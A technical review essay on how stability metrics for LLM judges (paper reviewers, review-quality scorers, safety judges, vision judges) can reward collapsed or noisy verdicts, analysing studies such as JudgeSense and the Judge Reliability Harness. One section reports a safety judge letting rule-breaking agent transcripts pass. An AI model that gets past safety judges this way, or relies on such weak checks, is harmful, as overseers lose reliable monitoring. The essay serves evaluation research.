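GPT-5.5 seemed fairly robust. It gave the confident and hedged versions the same score 72% of the time, more often than any other reviewer, and changed only 6.6% of its verdicts. Yet its scores predicted acceptance barely better than a constant prediction would. Noise in conference decisions limits how good any reviewer's Brier score can be, but Claude did clearly better on the same decisions. GPT-5.5's scores may be stable partly because they differ little between papers. This is only a suspicion, because the study doesn't report how much any reviewer's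 scores vary between papers.

The study's other measure of quality can't settle the matter, because a judge can do well on it by giving every paper a score near the average. This measure, alignment, puts scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts the average gap between the LLM's score and the human average from 1. Claude got 0.882, above the 0.835 that one human reviewer achieved against the others. If the human averages varied as much as in Fichtl and colleagues' sample, a judge that gave every paper the overall average would miss by about one point on a nine-point range, for an alignment of roughly 0.89.

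No AUROC or Brier score is available for Gemma3, Qwen3 VL or GLM4.7. In a separate test by Fichtl and colleagues, a model with the same name and size as Qwen3 VL scored accepted papers only 0.09 points above rejected ones. In this experiment, hedging alone moved Qwen3 VL's average score by 0.31. The comparison is rough because the prompts and papers differed, but Qwen3 VL may well combine saturated verdicts with scores that barely differ between papers.

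### A deliberately biased reviewer

The reviewers' lack of preference between native and non-native style could mean that they were fair or that the rewrites were too subtle to expose a bias. To find out, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the reviewers to place substantial weight on linguistic style and presentation, and repeated the comparison on 126 papers. In the table, each arrow runs from the result under the normal prompt to the result under the biased one. The ratio is the number of times the native version scored higher divided by the number of times the non-native version did.

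| Reviewer | Ratio | Same score | Only native version passes | Only non-native version passes | Average, native version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2 → 6.8 | 71% → 69% | 3.2% → 14.3% | 4.0% → 0.8% | 3.5 → 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8 → 4.3 | 62% → 45% | 7.1% → 19.0% | 7.9% → 4.0% | 4.3 → 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.1 → 2.2 | 36% → 49% | 9.5% → 4.8% | 11.9% → 2.4% | 4.8 → 6.5 |
| GLM4.7 | 1.1 → 1.0 | 27% → 26% | 14.3% → 9.1% | 12.7% → 6.6% | 6.1 → 6.6 |
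| Gemma3 | 1.6 → 2.9 | 50% → 79% | 0.8% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 7.2 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3 VL | 1.4 → 1.7 | 67% → 56% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 7.9 → 8.4 |

The preference for native style became significant for GPT-5.5, Claude, Gemini and Gemma3, so the test can evidently detect this kind of bias in those four models. It detected none in GLM4.7 or Qwen3 VL, so the original null result is weaker evidence that those two are unbiased.

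The biased prompt doubled Gemini's ratio but cut its total flip rate from 21.4% to 7.2%, because its average score rose to 6.5 and left fewer papers near the pass mark. A tester who compared the two prompts by flip rate would therefore choose the biased one.

Gemma3's scores would mislead the same tester even without a pass mark. Half the papers got different scores for their two versions under the normal prompt, but only 21% did under the biased prompt. The few remaining differences favoured native style more strongly. Perhaps Gemma3 gave most papers the same high score under the biased prompt, which would make this a case of compression, but the spread of its scores between papers isn't reported.

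The biased prompt's omissions, rather than its instruction about style, may have raised the averages. The prompt left out the reviewing criteria, the meanings of the ten scores and the separate ratings for qualities such as soundness. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested a prompt with the same omissions and no instruction about style, but only on Claude. It raised Claude's average from 4.3 to 4.7 and produced no preference between the styles. For Claude, the instruction caused the preference and the omissions probably caused most of the rise. Gemini's much larger rise could have either cause. In both cases, the flip rate did not reveal the bias because the scores were higher.

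### Twenty-nine measures of review quality

The other experiment used peer reviews. In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested 29 metrics from four earlier systems. The metrics use an LLM to score the content of a review, such as its depth, its fairness or the number of useful suggestions. The data were 674 human reviews of 160 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, plus six LLM rewrites of each review, or 4,044 rewrites in total. Three graduate students checked 50 of the rewrites, and 94% of their judgements were that the rewrite and the original would give an author essentially equivalent feedback.

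For each pair, Amirshahi and colleagues subtracted the original's score from the rewrite's. The first of their two questions about these differences was whether rewriting shifts scores in a consistent direction. They checked this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the total rank of the increases with that of the decreases. If the totals are more unequal than chance would plausibly produce, the metric counts as sensitive.

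A study that finds no shift may have been too small to detect one, so the second question is whether any average shift is small enough to ignore. An equivalence test assumes that the shift is at least as large as some bound, δ, unless the data provide enough evidence against this. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against a shift of +δ or more and one against −δ or less. A metric that passes both counts as robust. Because they tested 29 metrics, Amirshahi and colleagues lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/29, or about 0.0017.

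With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 23 metrics were sensitive and the other six were robust. Rewriting raised scores on most of the sensitive metrics. One overall score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 5.6 points. Scores from ScholarPeer, which compares each review with a human-written one, fell. The largest drop was 1.2 points out of 10, for analytical depth. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that these scores fell because rewriting made the reviews look less like the human reference.

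The six robust metrics count or detect fairly concrete things, such as criticisms or comments on methods, and Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that concrete metrics are more stable than broad impressions. When they repeated the analysis with Gemini 2.5 Flash, five of the 29 classifications changed, but three of those five were among the six robust metrics, which weakens the evidence for their conclusion.

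### What the equivalence test can't see

Everything in an equivalence test depends on the bound. Amirshahi and colleagues set it at

δ = 0.2 × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The figure of 0.2 is a common convention for a small effect, and scaling it by σ lets one rule cover metrics with different ranges. For n independent pairs, the test statistic is

t = (δ − |average difference|) / (σ / √n) = √n × (0.2 − |average difference| / σ)

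and the metric passes if t is above about 2.9. The spread of scores between different reviews appears nowhere in this formula. Nor does the test ask whether individual scores stay the same. It asks only whether the average change is small compared with how much the changes vary.

A judge that scored every review at random would have an average difference near zero and a large σ. Most of the metrics used one review per paper for each rewriting condition, which gives about 960 pairs. With that many pairs, t would be around 6, so the random judge would almost always count as robust.

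Total Insights, one of the six robust metrics, is the number of separate points that the judge extracts from a review. After a faithful rewrite, the number fell by only 0.36 on average, well within the bound of 0.92. But the differences had a standard deviation of 4.6, so rewriting commonly moved the count up or down by several points. Some of that variation is probably noise that the judge would show even on identical text, which the study doesn't measure separately. "Robust" here means that rewriting doesn't favour one version on average, and we can infer little from it about whether a particular review would keep its score.

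An earlier anonymous draft of *Judging a Review by its Cover* happens to show what the bound does when σ changes. Relevance Alignment, a metric scored from 0 to 5, had the same average shift of +0.012 in both versions:

| | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the differences (σ) | 0.129 | 0.060 |
| Equivalence bound (0.2 × σ) | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Equivalence test, p | 0.0003 | 0.446 |
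| Robust? | Yes | No |

The metric did worse the less the individual scores moved. The two versions describe the averaging of scores differently, which may explain the change in σ. Amirshahi and colleagues warn in the final version that their classification holds only for this choice of bound. The Wilcoxon result is no more informative, because a shift of 0.012 on a five-point range counts as sensitive under that test.

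Replacing σ in the bound with the spread between reviews would improve the test, because it would compare the average shift with the differences that the metric is supposed to measure. But the test would still miss some collapsed metrics. For example, a metric could give 95% of reviews a 1.0 and the rest a 0.8 at random, with the scores reassigned after each rewrite. Its average shift would be about zero, so with enough pairs it would pass under any bound above zero. A tester would also need the correlation between original and rewritten scores, or an intraclass correlation, either of which would be about zero for this metric.

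### Two metrics that might be clustered

Amirshahi and colleagues do not report how much each metric's scores vary between reviews. Whether any of the six metrics is robust only because it gives nearly every review the same score therefore has to be judged from indirect evidence.

Actionability Score is the most plausible candidate for false robustness. Its rewrite differences averaged 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.058. The metric comes from *ReviewEval* (Kirtani, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which uses an LLM to extract each criticism, comment on methods and suggestion from a review. The LLM then checks whether each point is specific, whether it is feasible and whether it explains how to make the change. The score is the share of points that meet at least one of these criteria. That standard is easy to meet, and a judge that accepted almost every point would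 give almost every review a score near 1.

The earlier formula for the spread of rewrite differences, s × √(2(1 − r)), shows how much depends on the missing number.

| Assumed spread between reviews (s) | Implied correlation (r) |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 0.041 | 0 |

Actionability Score's label would be accurate at 0.12, but at 0.041 the score would be pure noise. It would then be much like the hypothetical metric that gives 95% of reviews a 1.0, whose differences have a standard deviation of about 0.06.

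The available evidence favours the higher figure. Kirtani and colleagues scored expert reviews of 16 papers and got 0.75 ± 0.12, and their averages for different AI reviewers ranged from 0.46 to 0.79. In the published version of the same work, Garg, Prasad and colleagues (2025) report that their own AI reviewer beat expert reviews by 47.62% on actionable insights. A metric whose scores barely differ between reviews could hardly have shown that gap. But those tests used other judges and, in part, AI-written reviews, and GPT-5-mini might score human-written reviews higher.

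Relevance Alignment scores look even more likely to be clustered. This metric, from *RottenReviews* (Ebrahimi, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2025), rates how relevant a review is to the scope of the paper. Nearly any genuine review is relevant to the paper it discusses, so a judge could reasonably give almost all of them top marks. The metric's score changes after rewriting had a standard deviation of 0.060, about a fifth of the figure for the other five RottenReviews metrics on the same scale. Its average score rose by 0.012, while theirs rose by 0.29 to 0.38. A ceiling on scores would produce both patterns, but so would a metric that really ignored polish.

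Human annotators did see differences in relevance. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.33 with review length, which would be impossible if they had given every review the same rating. Ebrahimi and colleagues found rank correlations below 0.5 between LLM and human ratings on every dimension, but they don't report how widely the LLM ratings varied.

Relevance Alignment scores may be clustered. The draft called the metric robust and the final version called it sensitive, but neither based its label on clustering. It is therefore possible, but not established, that a "robust" label concealed collapsed scores in this study, whereas Gemma3 demonstrably responded to rewording in ways its verdicts did not show.

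## Experiments that reword the judge's instructions

When only the instructions change, repeat agreement (how often a judge gives the same verdict on an identical prompt) shows how much of the change in verdicts comes from the judge's own randomness. The JudgeSense benchmark measures repeat agreement for every judge it covers.

### Agreement across wordings, minus repeat agreement

Bellibatlu and colleagues collected 880 items for four tasks. Depending on the task, the judge labels a statement as factually correct or incorrect, rates a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, picks the more relevant of two passages for a medical search query, or picks the better of two chatbot answers. Each task has five wordings of the same instruction. The researchers gave the judge every item under two of these wordings, then sent the same prompts again unchanged.

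A judge's score is the share of items that get the same verdict under both wordings, minus its repeat agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave 79.2% of the summaries the same coherence rating under both wordings and 99.8% the same rating on a repeat, so rewording lowered its agreement by 20.6 percentage points. The table gives the average score for judges whose repeat agreement on the task was at least 90%.

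| Task | Items | Judges | Average change in agreement | Clearly a loss of more than 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 250 | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | 250 | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | 130 | 20 | −0.045 | No |
| Relevance | 250 | 24 | −0.034 | No |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results. All four losses would qualify if the 25 judges were independent. But the judges come from only eight vendors, seven of them from Alibaba, and models from one vendor tend to share weaknesses. After allowing for this, only the losses on coherence and factuality qualify, and the other two tasks may still have a loss that matters. On relevance, 13 of the 24 judges had too little data to detect an effect as small as the one they showed.

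### What a loss of zero can mean

Suppose a judge gives verdict k to an item with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other. Its expected agreement across wordings is Σ p_k q_k, and its repeat agreement, averaged over the two wordings, is ½(Σ p_k² + Σ q_k²). Subtracting the second from the first gives the expression that Bellibatlu and colleagues use:

expected change in agreement = −½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

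The best possible value is therefore zero, and a judge scores zero whenever its probabilities are the same under both wordings. The table shows five cases for a yes-or-no question.

| Chance of "yes" under each wording | Repeat agreement | Agreement across wordings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, then 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 80%, then 20% | 0.68 | 0.32 | −0.36 |
| 60%, then 40% | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.04 |
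| 50% both times (a coin flip) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100% both times, for every item | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the first three rows, rewording reverses the judge's most likely verdict. The measured loss of agreement shrinks from 1.00 to 0.04 only because the judge gets noisier, so it agrees with itself less often even when the wording stays the same.

Two of the coherence results illustrate this. One copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating 62.8% of the time across wordings and 63.0% of the time on a repeat, for a loss of 0.002. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same rating 66.8% of the time across wordings and 100% of the time on a repeat, for a loss of 0.332. By loss alone, DeepSeek looks almost perfectly steady and Llama ranks as the worst judge in the study, although rewording the prompt changed their ratings about equally often.

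The same model can also appear more robust to rewording when the test setup is noisier. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches of fifty and gave the tester no control over temperature. On coherence, its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%, and its repeat agreement fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The loss from rewording, which is the difference between the two, therefore shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 percentage points.

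This is why the averages exclude the 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task with repeat agreement below 90%. Including them would lower the coherence loss from 0.181 to 0.158. The filter removes a judge that answers at random but not one that always gives the same answer, since that judge has perfect repeat agreement and no coherence loss.

### Perfect scores from a fixed layout

The withdrawn first version of JudgeSense shows how a benchmark can accidentally reward false robustness. It had no repeat baseline and scored judges only on their agreement across wordings. In the relevance and preference tasks, the correct candidate always came first. Twelve of the thirteen judges answered "A" to every pair under every wording, so they scored a perfect 1.000 on both tasks. The software also recorded their undefined kappa as 1.0.

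Bellibatlu and colleagues flagged these scores as uninformative even then, and attributed them to position bias, the habit of favouring whichever answer comes first. But "A" was always the correct answer, so a judge that read both candidates and chose correctly would also have answered "A" every time.

The current version shows each pair in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" is right only half the time. No judge now picks "A" more than 60% of the time, and the median judge picks it close to 50% of the time on both tasks. At least six of the judges that used to answer "A" every time are also in the new version, so many of the old perfect scores may have come from correct answers rather than position bias, though the items have changed too.

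Swapping the order of the candidates doesn't change what the stability score rewards, because wordings are still compared with the candidates in the same order. A judge that always answers "A" therefore still agrees with itself completely. The swap adds a second measurement, accuracy, on which that judge fails.

Another defect in the first version favoured constant judges more directly. One factuality instruction asked whether a response contained errors, so "YES" meant the opposite of what it meant in the other instructions. A judge that answered both questions correctly therefore counted as unstable, and one that always answered "YES" counted as consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues noticed the problem because the apparent flip rate was nearly identical for every judge.

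The old coherence data also include a judge, Mistral 7B, whose ratings seem to have clustered for reasons unrelated to the layout. It gave the same rating under both wordings 48.0% of the time, not far below DeepSeek-R1's 52.8%, but its kappa was −0.08, against 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 52% for Mistral and 29% for DeepSeek-R1. The data are withdrawn, so this only illustrates how judges with similar raw agreement can be very different.

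### Checks for collapsed verdicts

A reviewer of the first version objected that the score rewards compressed output. In response, Bellibatlu and colleagues also measured the entropy of each judge's verdicts and compared the judge's accuracy with that of always giving the same answer.

| Task | Lowest entropy of any judge (bits) | Entropy of evenly spread verdicts | Best judge's accuracy | Accuracy of the best constant answer |
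|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.500 |
| Coherence | 1.031 | 2.322 | 0.452 | 0.348 |
| Relevance | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.899 | 0.500 |
| Preference | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.892 | 0.500 |

The lowest entropy anywhere is 0.881 bits, for Magistral Small on preference. This corresponds to roughly a 70–30 split between the two answers, which is uneven but far from constant.

The coherence figures are less reassuring. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that no judge treated the scale as having only two points, because thirteen judges used all five ratings and the other twelve used four. But these counts include ratings that a judge used only once. A judge that gave one rating to 72% of the summaries, another to 25%, and two more to the remaining 3% would have used four ratings with an entropy of about 1.02 bits, close to the lowest value observed. At least one judge's coherence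 ratings may therefore have been quite compressed.

Entropy also can't show whether varied verdicts depend on the items. Accuracy on three tasks shows that they do for most judges. All 25 judges exceeded 70% on relevance, 24 exceeded 65% on preference and 21 exceeded 75% on factuality. On relevance and preference, a program that always picked the longer text would be right about half the time, so the judges can't have reached these figures by choosing on length alone.

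On coherence, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the human rating on 45.2% of the summaries, while a judge that always answered "4" would match 34.8%. Only six of the 25 judges exceeded 40%. This is weak evidence that the judges distinguish between summaries, but exact agreement is a strict measure. The human rating is the rounded average of three people's ratings, and a judge that ranks summaries perfectly but rates them all a point too low would almost never match it.

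Agreement between wordings is a better test of whether judges have collapsed. The median quadratically weighted kappa on coherence was 0.82, which a collapsed judge couldn't achieve. A typical judge's ratings therefore differed between summaries and kept much of the same pattern after rewording. Kappa doesn't show whether that pattern matches what people mean by coherence. A correlation with the human ratings would test this more directly than exact matches do.

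Refusals can create another kind of false robustness, because a judge that refused every prompt would agree with itself perfectly if refusals counted as verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 24.7% of the relevance prompts, which concern COVID-19, while Haiku declined none. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore exclude refusals from the comparison and report them separately. They count unreadable answers as disagreements.

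### Fewer labels, fewer visible changes

A judge has more ways to change its answer on a five-point scale than on a yes-or-no question. To see how much of the coherence loss comes from the scale, Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and ratings of 1 to 3 into "low", and recalculated the loss from the same answers. The loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074.

The judges did not become steadier, because the calculation reused answers they had already given. A change from 4 to 5 no longer counted, and most changes on this task were of one point. Coherence had looked about three times as sensitive as factuality, but with two labels the ratio is only about 1.3. A different dividing line would give a different figure. If nearly all the ratings fell on one side of the line, the loss would almost disappear because of saturation.

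The same reasoning applies to tasks that had only two labels from the start. Relevance has the smallest loss in the study, perhaps because judges choose consistently between two passages. But if a judge's preference for passage A weakened from overwhelming to slight, the judge would still answer "A", and the benchmark would record no change. A small loss on a two-label task is therefore not a reason to prefer two-label judges.

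### High overlap on yes-or-no tasks

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which raw agreement and chance-corrected agreement ranked tasks in opposite orders. The experiment covered 825 conditions, from 33 pairings of datasets and judging tasks, five models, and five wordings of each instruction. Some tasks were yes-or-no judgments about the quality of dialogue, such as whether a reply was understandable, and the others used scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10.

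| | Yes-or-no tasks | Tasks with longer scales |
|---|---|---|
| Raw overlap | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.214 | 0.28 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the usual chance correction to more than two sets of verdicts. The overlap figures look low because they must count only items on which every verdict matches. With five yes-or-no verdicts, at least four of the ten pairs always match, so an average over pairs could not be as low as 0.32.

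Chance alone can produce an overlap of 0.32 on yes-or-no tasks. A judge that answered "yes" at random 80% of the time would give all five wordings the same answer with probability 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or about 0.33. If the judge instead picked at random from a five-point scale, with each rating equally likely, the probability would be only 0.0016. An overlap of 0.14 on the longer scales can therefore be better evidence of stability than 0.32 on the yes-or-no tasks.

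Low kappas on yes-or-no questions don't prove that the judges failed to distinguish between replies, since nearly every reply in a dataset may really be understandable. Subasic and colleagues don't report the share of "yes" answers, so it is unclear how lopsided the verdicts were.

Their advice doesn't follow from their correction for chance. They recommend a single prompt for yes-or-no tasks and several prompts for longer scales, because the default wording matched the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time on yes-or-no tasks but only 44.0% of the time on longer scales. But five yes-or-no verdicts always have a majority, and a judge that answered "yes" at random 95% of the time would also match its own majority about 95% of the time. For scales, they counted a match only if more than half the wordings gave the same score, which is much less likely to happen by chance.

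Subasic and colleagues also measured repeat agreement by running identical prompts five times on 100 items per model. At a temperature close to zero, Fleiss' kappa was 0.89. Rewording lowered it to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or to about 0.40 according to the averages in its table of results by task, which is a large drop either way. But repeating identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7 also lowered kappa, to 0.39. If the main experiment had been run at that temperature, ordinary randomness could have been mistaken for sensitivity to wording.

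### Rewording a scoring rubric

In both experiments, each judge read the reworded instructions directly. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested RULERS, a method that puts several steps between the rubric and the score. A language model first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist. The judge then answers each checklist item and quotes evidence from the text. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results into scores.

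Hong and colleagues ran RULERS and four other scoring methods with GPT-4o-mini on two sets of essays, a set of summaries and a set of short texts generated from data. Each method received the original rubric, a version that listed the score levels in reverse order, and a paraphrase, which in one example changed "crystal clear and completely logical" to "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning". For each version, they measured the weighted kappa between the method's scores and human scores. The kappa for RULERS changed relatively little, while the kappa for methods that worked directly from the rubric's text tended to change more.

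This design guards against false robustness better than counting unchanged scores, because a judge that gave nearly every item the same score would have a kappa near zero under all three rubrics, even if its scores never changed. With the original rubrics, RULERS reached kappas of 0.71 and 0.53 on the essays, 0.61 on the generated texts and 0.40 on the summaries, so its scores clearly distinguished between items.

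The spread of RULERS's scores is not additional evidence of this, because the method's last step maps them onto the distribution of human scores, which guarantees a similar spread. Hong and colleagues show in a control experiment that the mapping can't add information the scores lack. They applied it to another method's scores for the summaries, and that method, AutoScore, had a kappa of 0.066 both before and after.

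Stable agreement with people also doesn't mean that individual scores stayed the same. When two sets of scores have the same mean and spread, their weighted kappa equals their correlation. If the scores under two rubrics each correlate at 0.71 with the human scores, their correlation with each other could in principle be as low as 2 × 0.71² − 1, or about 0.01. It is surely much higher in practice, but finding out whether a paraphrased rubric would change one essay's mark requires comparing the two rubrics' scores directly.

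### Do LLM judges make prompt sensitivity disappear?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) used LLM judges in *Flaw or Artifact?* to argue that prompt sensitivity is mostly an illusion. They gave seven language models questions from six benchmarks in twelve wordings each. They reworded the prompts for the tested models but kept the judge's instructions the same. The judge only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference answer.

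On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under conventional automatic scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. The standard deviation of accuracy across wordings was 0.28 with that scoring and 0.005 with an LLM judge. Hua and colleagues conclude that older scoring methods had marked correct answers wrong because they came in an unexpected form.

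On ARC-Challenge, the judge's average scores ranged from 83% for Llama 3.1 to 96% for GPT-4.1 mini. The variation therefore did not disappear because the judge accepted every answer, which would have given every model 100% under every wording. Three people also marked 3,600 of the answers, and the kappa between their majority verdicts and the judge's was 0.92. Kappa was lowest, at 0.67, on questions about stories, where the people agreed with one another about as poorly.

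The averages conceal some sensitivity to wording because answers that became correct under a new wording largely offset answers that became wrong, not because verdicts were clustered. Total accuracy therefore barely moved, but according to the human markers, only 73% of questions were right under all twelve wordings or wrong under all twelve. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest multiple-choice set, the figure was 52%.

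How stable the model rankings are depends on which models are included. On GPQA Diamond, the average rank correlation between wordings was 0.50 for four small open-weight models and 0.90 for all seven. The three extra models were well ahead on ARC-Challenge, and rewording is less likely to change a ranking when the gaps between models are large. The judge was still an improvement over the older scoring method, which had produced a correlation of only 0.15 for the same four models.

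These results don't conflict with JudgeSense. Hua and colleagues show that a judge with a reference answer can recognise the same answer in different forms, but they did not test whether rewording the judge's instructions would change its verdicts.

### Whether to score stability on its own

JudgeSense, by design, calculates stability without using correct answers, and Bellibatlu and colleagues report accuracy separately. Chen and colleagues instead pair every measurement of stability with a measurement of discrimination.

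It is useful to measure stability separately from accuracy because stability can be calculated for tasks that have no agreed correct answer, and because separate figures show which fault needs fixing. A judge that is accurate on average but sensitive to phrasing may only need to be run with several prompts, while a stable judge that is wrong needs replacing. For coherence, a combined score would also have penalised judges for disagreements among the human annotators.

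Ranking judges by stability alone would put a judge that gives every item the same score first. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that choosing judges this way would favour ones that are "confidently and reproducibly incorrect".

Separating discrimination from correctness resolves part of the disagreement. JudgeSense already reports kappa alongside raw agreement, so its users could require a judge to score high on both. That would rule out a judge that gives every item the same score, without using any correct answers. A judge that consistently scores the wrong thing would still pass, and detecting it requires either outside labels or items that the tester has deliberately made better or worse.

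## Tests that pair harmless changes with changes that should alter the score

A paired test checks that a judge's score stays the same after a harmless change to an item and moves in the right direction after a change that makes the item better or worse. A judge that gives every item the same score passes the first check but fails the second.

This kind of testing is older than LLM judges. In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method for testing language software. Its invariance tests make edits that should leave the output unchanged, and its directional tests make edits that should shift the output in a particular direction. If a program rates the mood of hotel reviews, changing the name of the city should have no effect, and adding a complaint should not make the rating more positive.

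Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, applied this approach to 25 automatic metrics for generated text and found that the scores often didn't match human judgments of simple edits. According to *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), they compared the change in a metric's score with the change a person would make. This is stricter than checking only whether the score moves in the right direction, because a missing comma and a reversed conclusion should both lower a score, but by different amounts.

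LLM judges can do far better on harmless edits than on edits that should change their verdict. Chen and colleagues compared seven judges at thresholds that kept each judge's verdict the same on at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, still missed 44% of those edits. The judges do respond to content, since they changed their verdicts almost six times as often after a real change as after a harmless one.

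### The Judge Reliability Harness

Dev and colleagues at the research organisation RAND built the Judge Reliability Harness to generate both kinds of test for any judge. Its discriminative tests rewrite a response so that the correct label reverses. Its consistency tests keep the content but change the layout, wording or length. The harness also repeats identical items and can write new essays aimed at each level of a scale.

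They tried it on four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) with three sets of responses. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, and HarmBench covers harmful content more generally. Judges mostly answer yes or no on both. PERSUADE consists of school students' argumentative essays, which judges score from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the four judges gave the correct label, on average.

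| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical repeat | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout changes (three kinds) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Reversed label | 50% | 63% | Not run |

On FORTRESS, the judges did worst on the one test that required them to change their verdict, where they did no better than chance. But each test used only about ten items, so if a judge got five of ten right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

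Averaging the tests could hide a judge that gives every response the same label. Seven of the eight FORTRESS tests make harmless changes or none. If 90% of the original responses had the same correct label, a judge that always gave that label would score 90% on those seven tests and 10% on the eighth, where the correct labels are reversed. Its average would be 80%, slightly above the 78.75% of the best real judge, Llama 4 Maverick.

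Dev and colleagues conclude that judges are robust on the two safety sets and fragile on essays, but most of the apparent fragility comes from the longer essay scale. The averages over all tests and judges are 70% for FORTRESS, 65% for HarmBench and 48% for PERSUADE. A judge that picked labels at random would be right half the time on the safety sets, which have two labels, and a sixth of the time on the essays, which have six. Correcting for this as kappa does, and assuming that all labels are equally common, gives about 0.41, 0.30 and 0.37, which puts essay grading between the two safety sets.

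The harness also compares each verdict with the correct label, not with the judge's own earlier verdict. A judge that gives an essay a 4 every time, when the target is 3, is consistent but scores zero on that essay. The 38% for identical repeats on PERSUADE therefore doesn't measure noise, but it does provide a baseline for the other rows. Layout changes did not visibly reduce accuracy on the essays relative to that baseline, although Dev and colleagues report that formatting disrupts judges more than paraphrasing does. The HarmBench results support that claim better, since accuracy fell from 68% on repeats to between 50% and 62% after layout changes.

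The essay paraphrases may not have been harmless, because the judges were grading writing quality and GPT-4o mini had rewritten essays by schoolchildren. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the target on at least half of the ten paraphrased essays, but its average error over all ten was 1.2 points, so it missed the others by at least 2.4 points on average. Its scoring may have been erratic, or its scores may have changed because the paraphrasing made weak essays fluent.

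The judges clearly distinguished between the new essays written for different score levels. Their scores correlated with the intended levels at 0.90 to 0.96. Another language model had checked those levels, so the correlations measure agreement between models about what a 2 or a 5 looks like, and people might define the levels differently.

The harness can also edit the transcripts of AI agents, which record each step an agent took. For AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, Dev and colleagues produced 16 transcripts edited to break the grading rubric and 16 to satisfy it. They replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 here because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score.

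| Judge | Transcripts edited to satisfy the rubric | Transcripts edited to break it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.75% | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.75% | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.75% | 68.75% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 87.5% | 81.3% |

Opus 4.5 and Gemini have the same overall accuracy, but Opus let violations through and Gemini flagged transcripts that were fine. Opus got 15 of the compliant transcripts right and 11 of the 16 rule-breaking ones. A judge that passed everything would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so Opus leans in that direction but is far from it. Even that lean is uncertain, because a judge equally good at both would show a gap that large about one time in six. The groups also differ in preparation, since reviewers had to correct 14 of the rule-breaking transcripts by hand, partly because the editing model's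 safety training interfered, but only 2 of the compliant ones.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) points out that the harness changes the outputs being judged but never the rubric, so a judge could pass all of the harness's tests and still change its verdicts when someone rewords the rubric.

### Judges that look at images

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger paired test on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. The items were either written answers about an image or images generated from a written request. Gemini models edited good outputs to introduce errors, such as a labrador in place of a dalmatian or a shadow that points towards the light. Human annotators then checked more than 4,000 edits and separated those that should lower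 the score from those that should not, such as paraphrases.

The table gives the share of edits that produced no reaction, averaged over the four judges. When judges scored outputs one at a time, no reaction means the score did not change. When they scored outputs against a good reference, it means the edited output got a perfect score. When they compared the original and the edited version side by side, it means they did not prefer the original. A good judge would have a high share for harmless edits and a low share for errors.

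| Method | Written answers, harmless edit | Written answers, error | Images, harmless edit | Images, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single outputs, plain prompt | 46% | 40% | 62% | 52% |
| Single outputs, named criteria | 33% | 28% | 49% | 39% |
| With a reference | 23% | 19% | 34% | 27% |
| Side by side, plain prompt | 15% | 16% | 28% | 33% |

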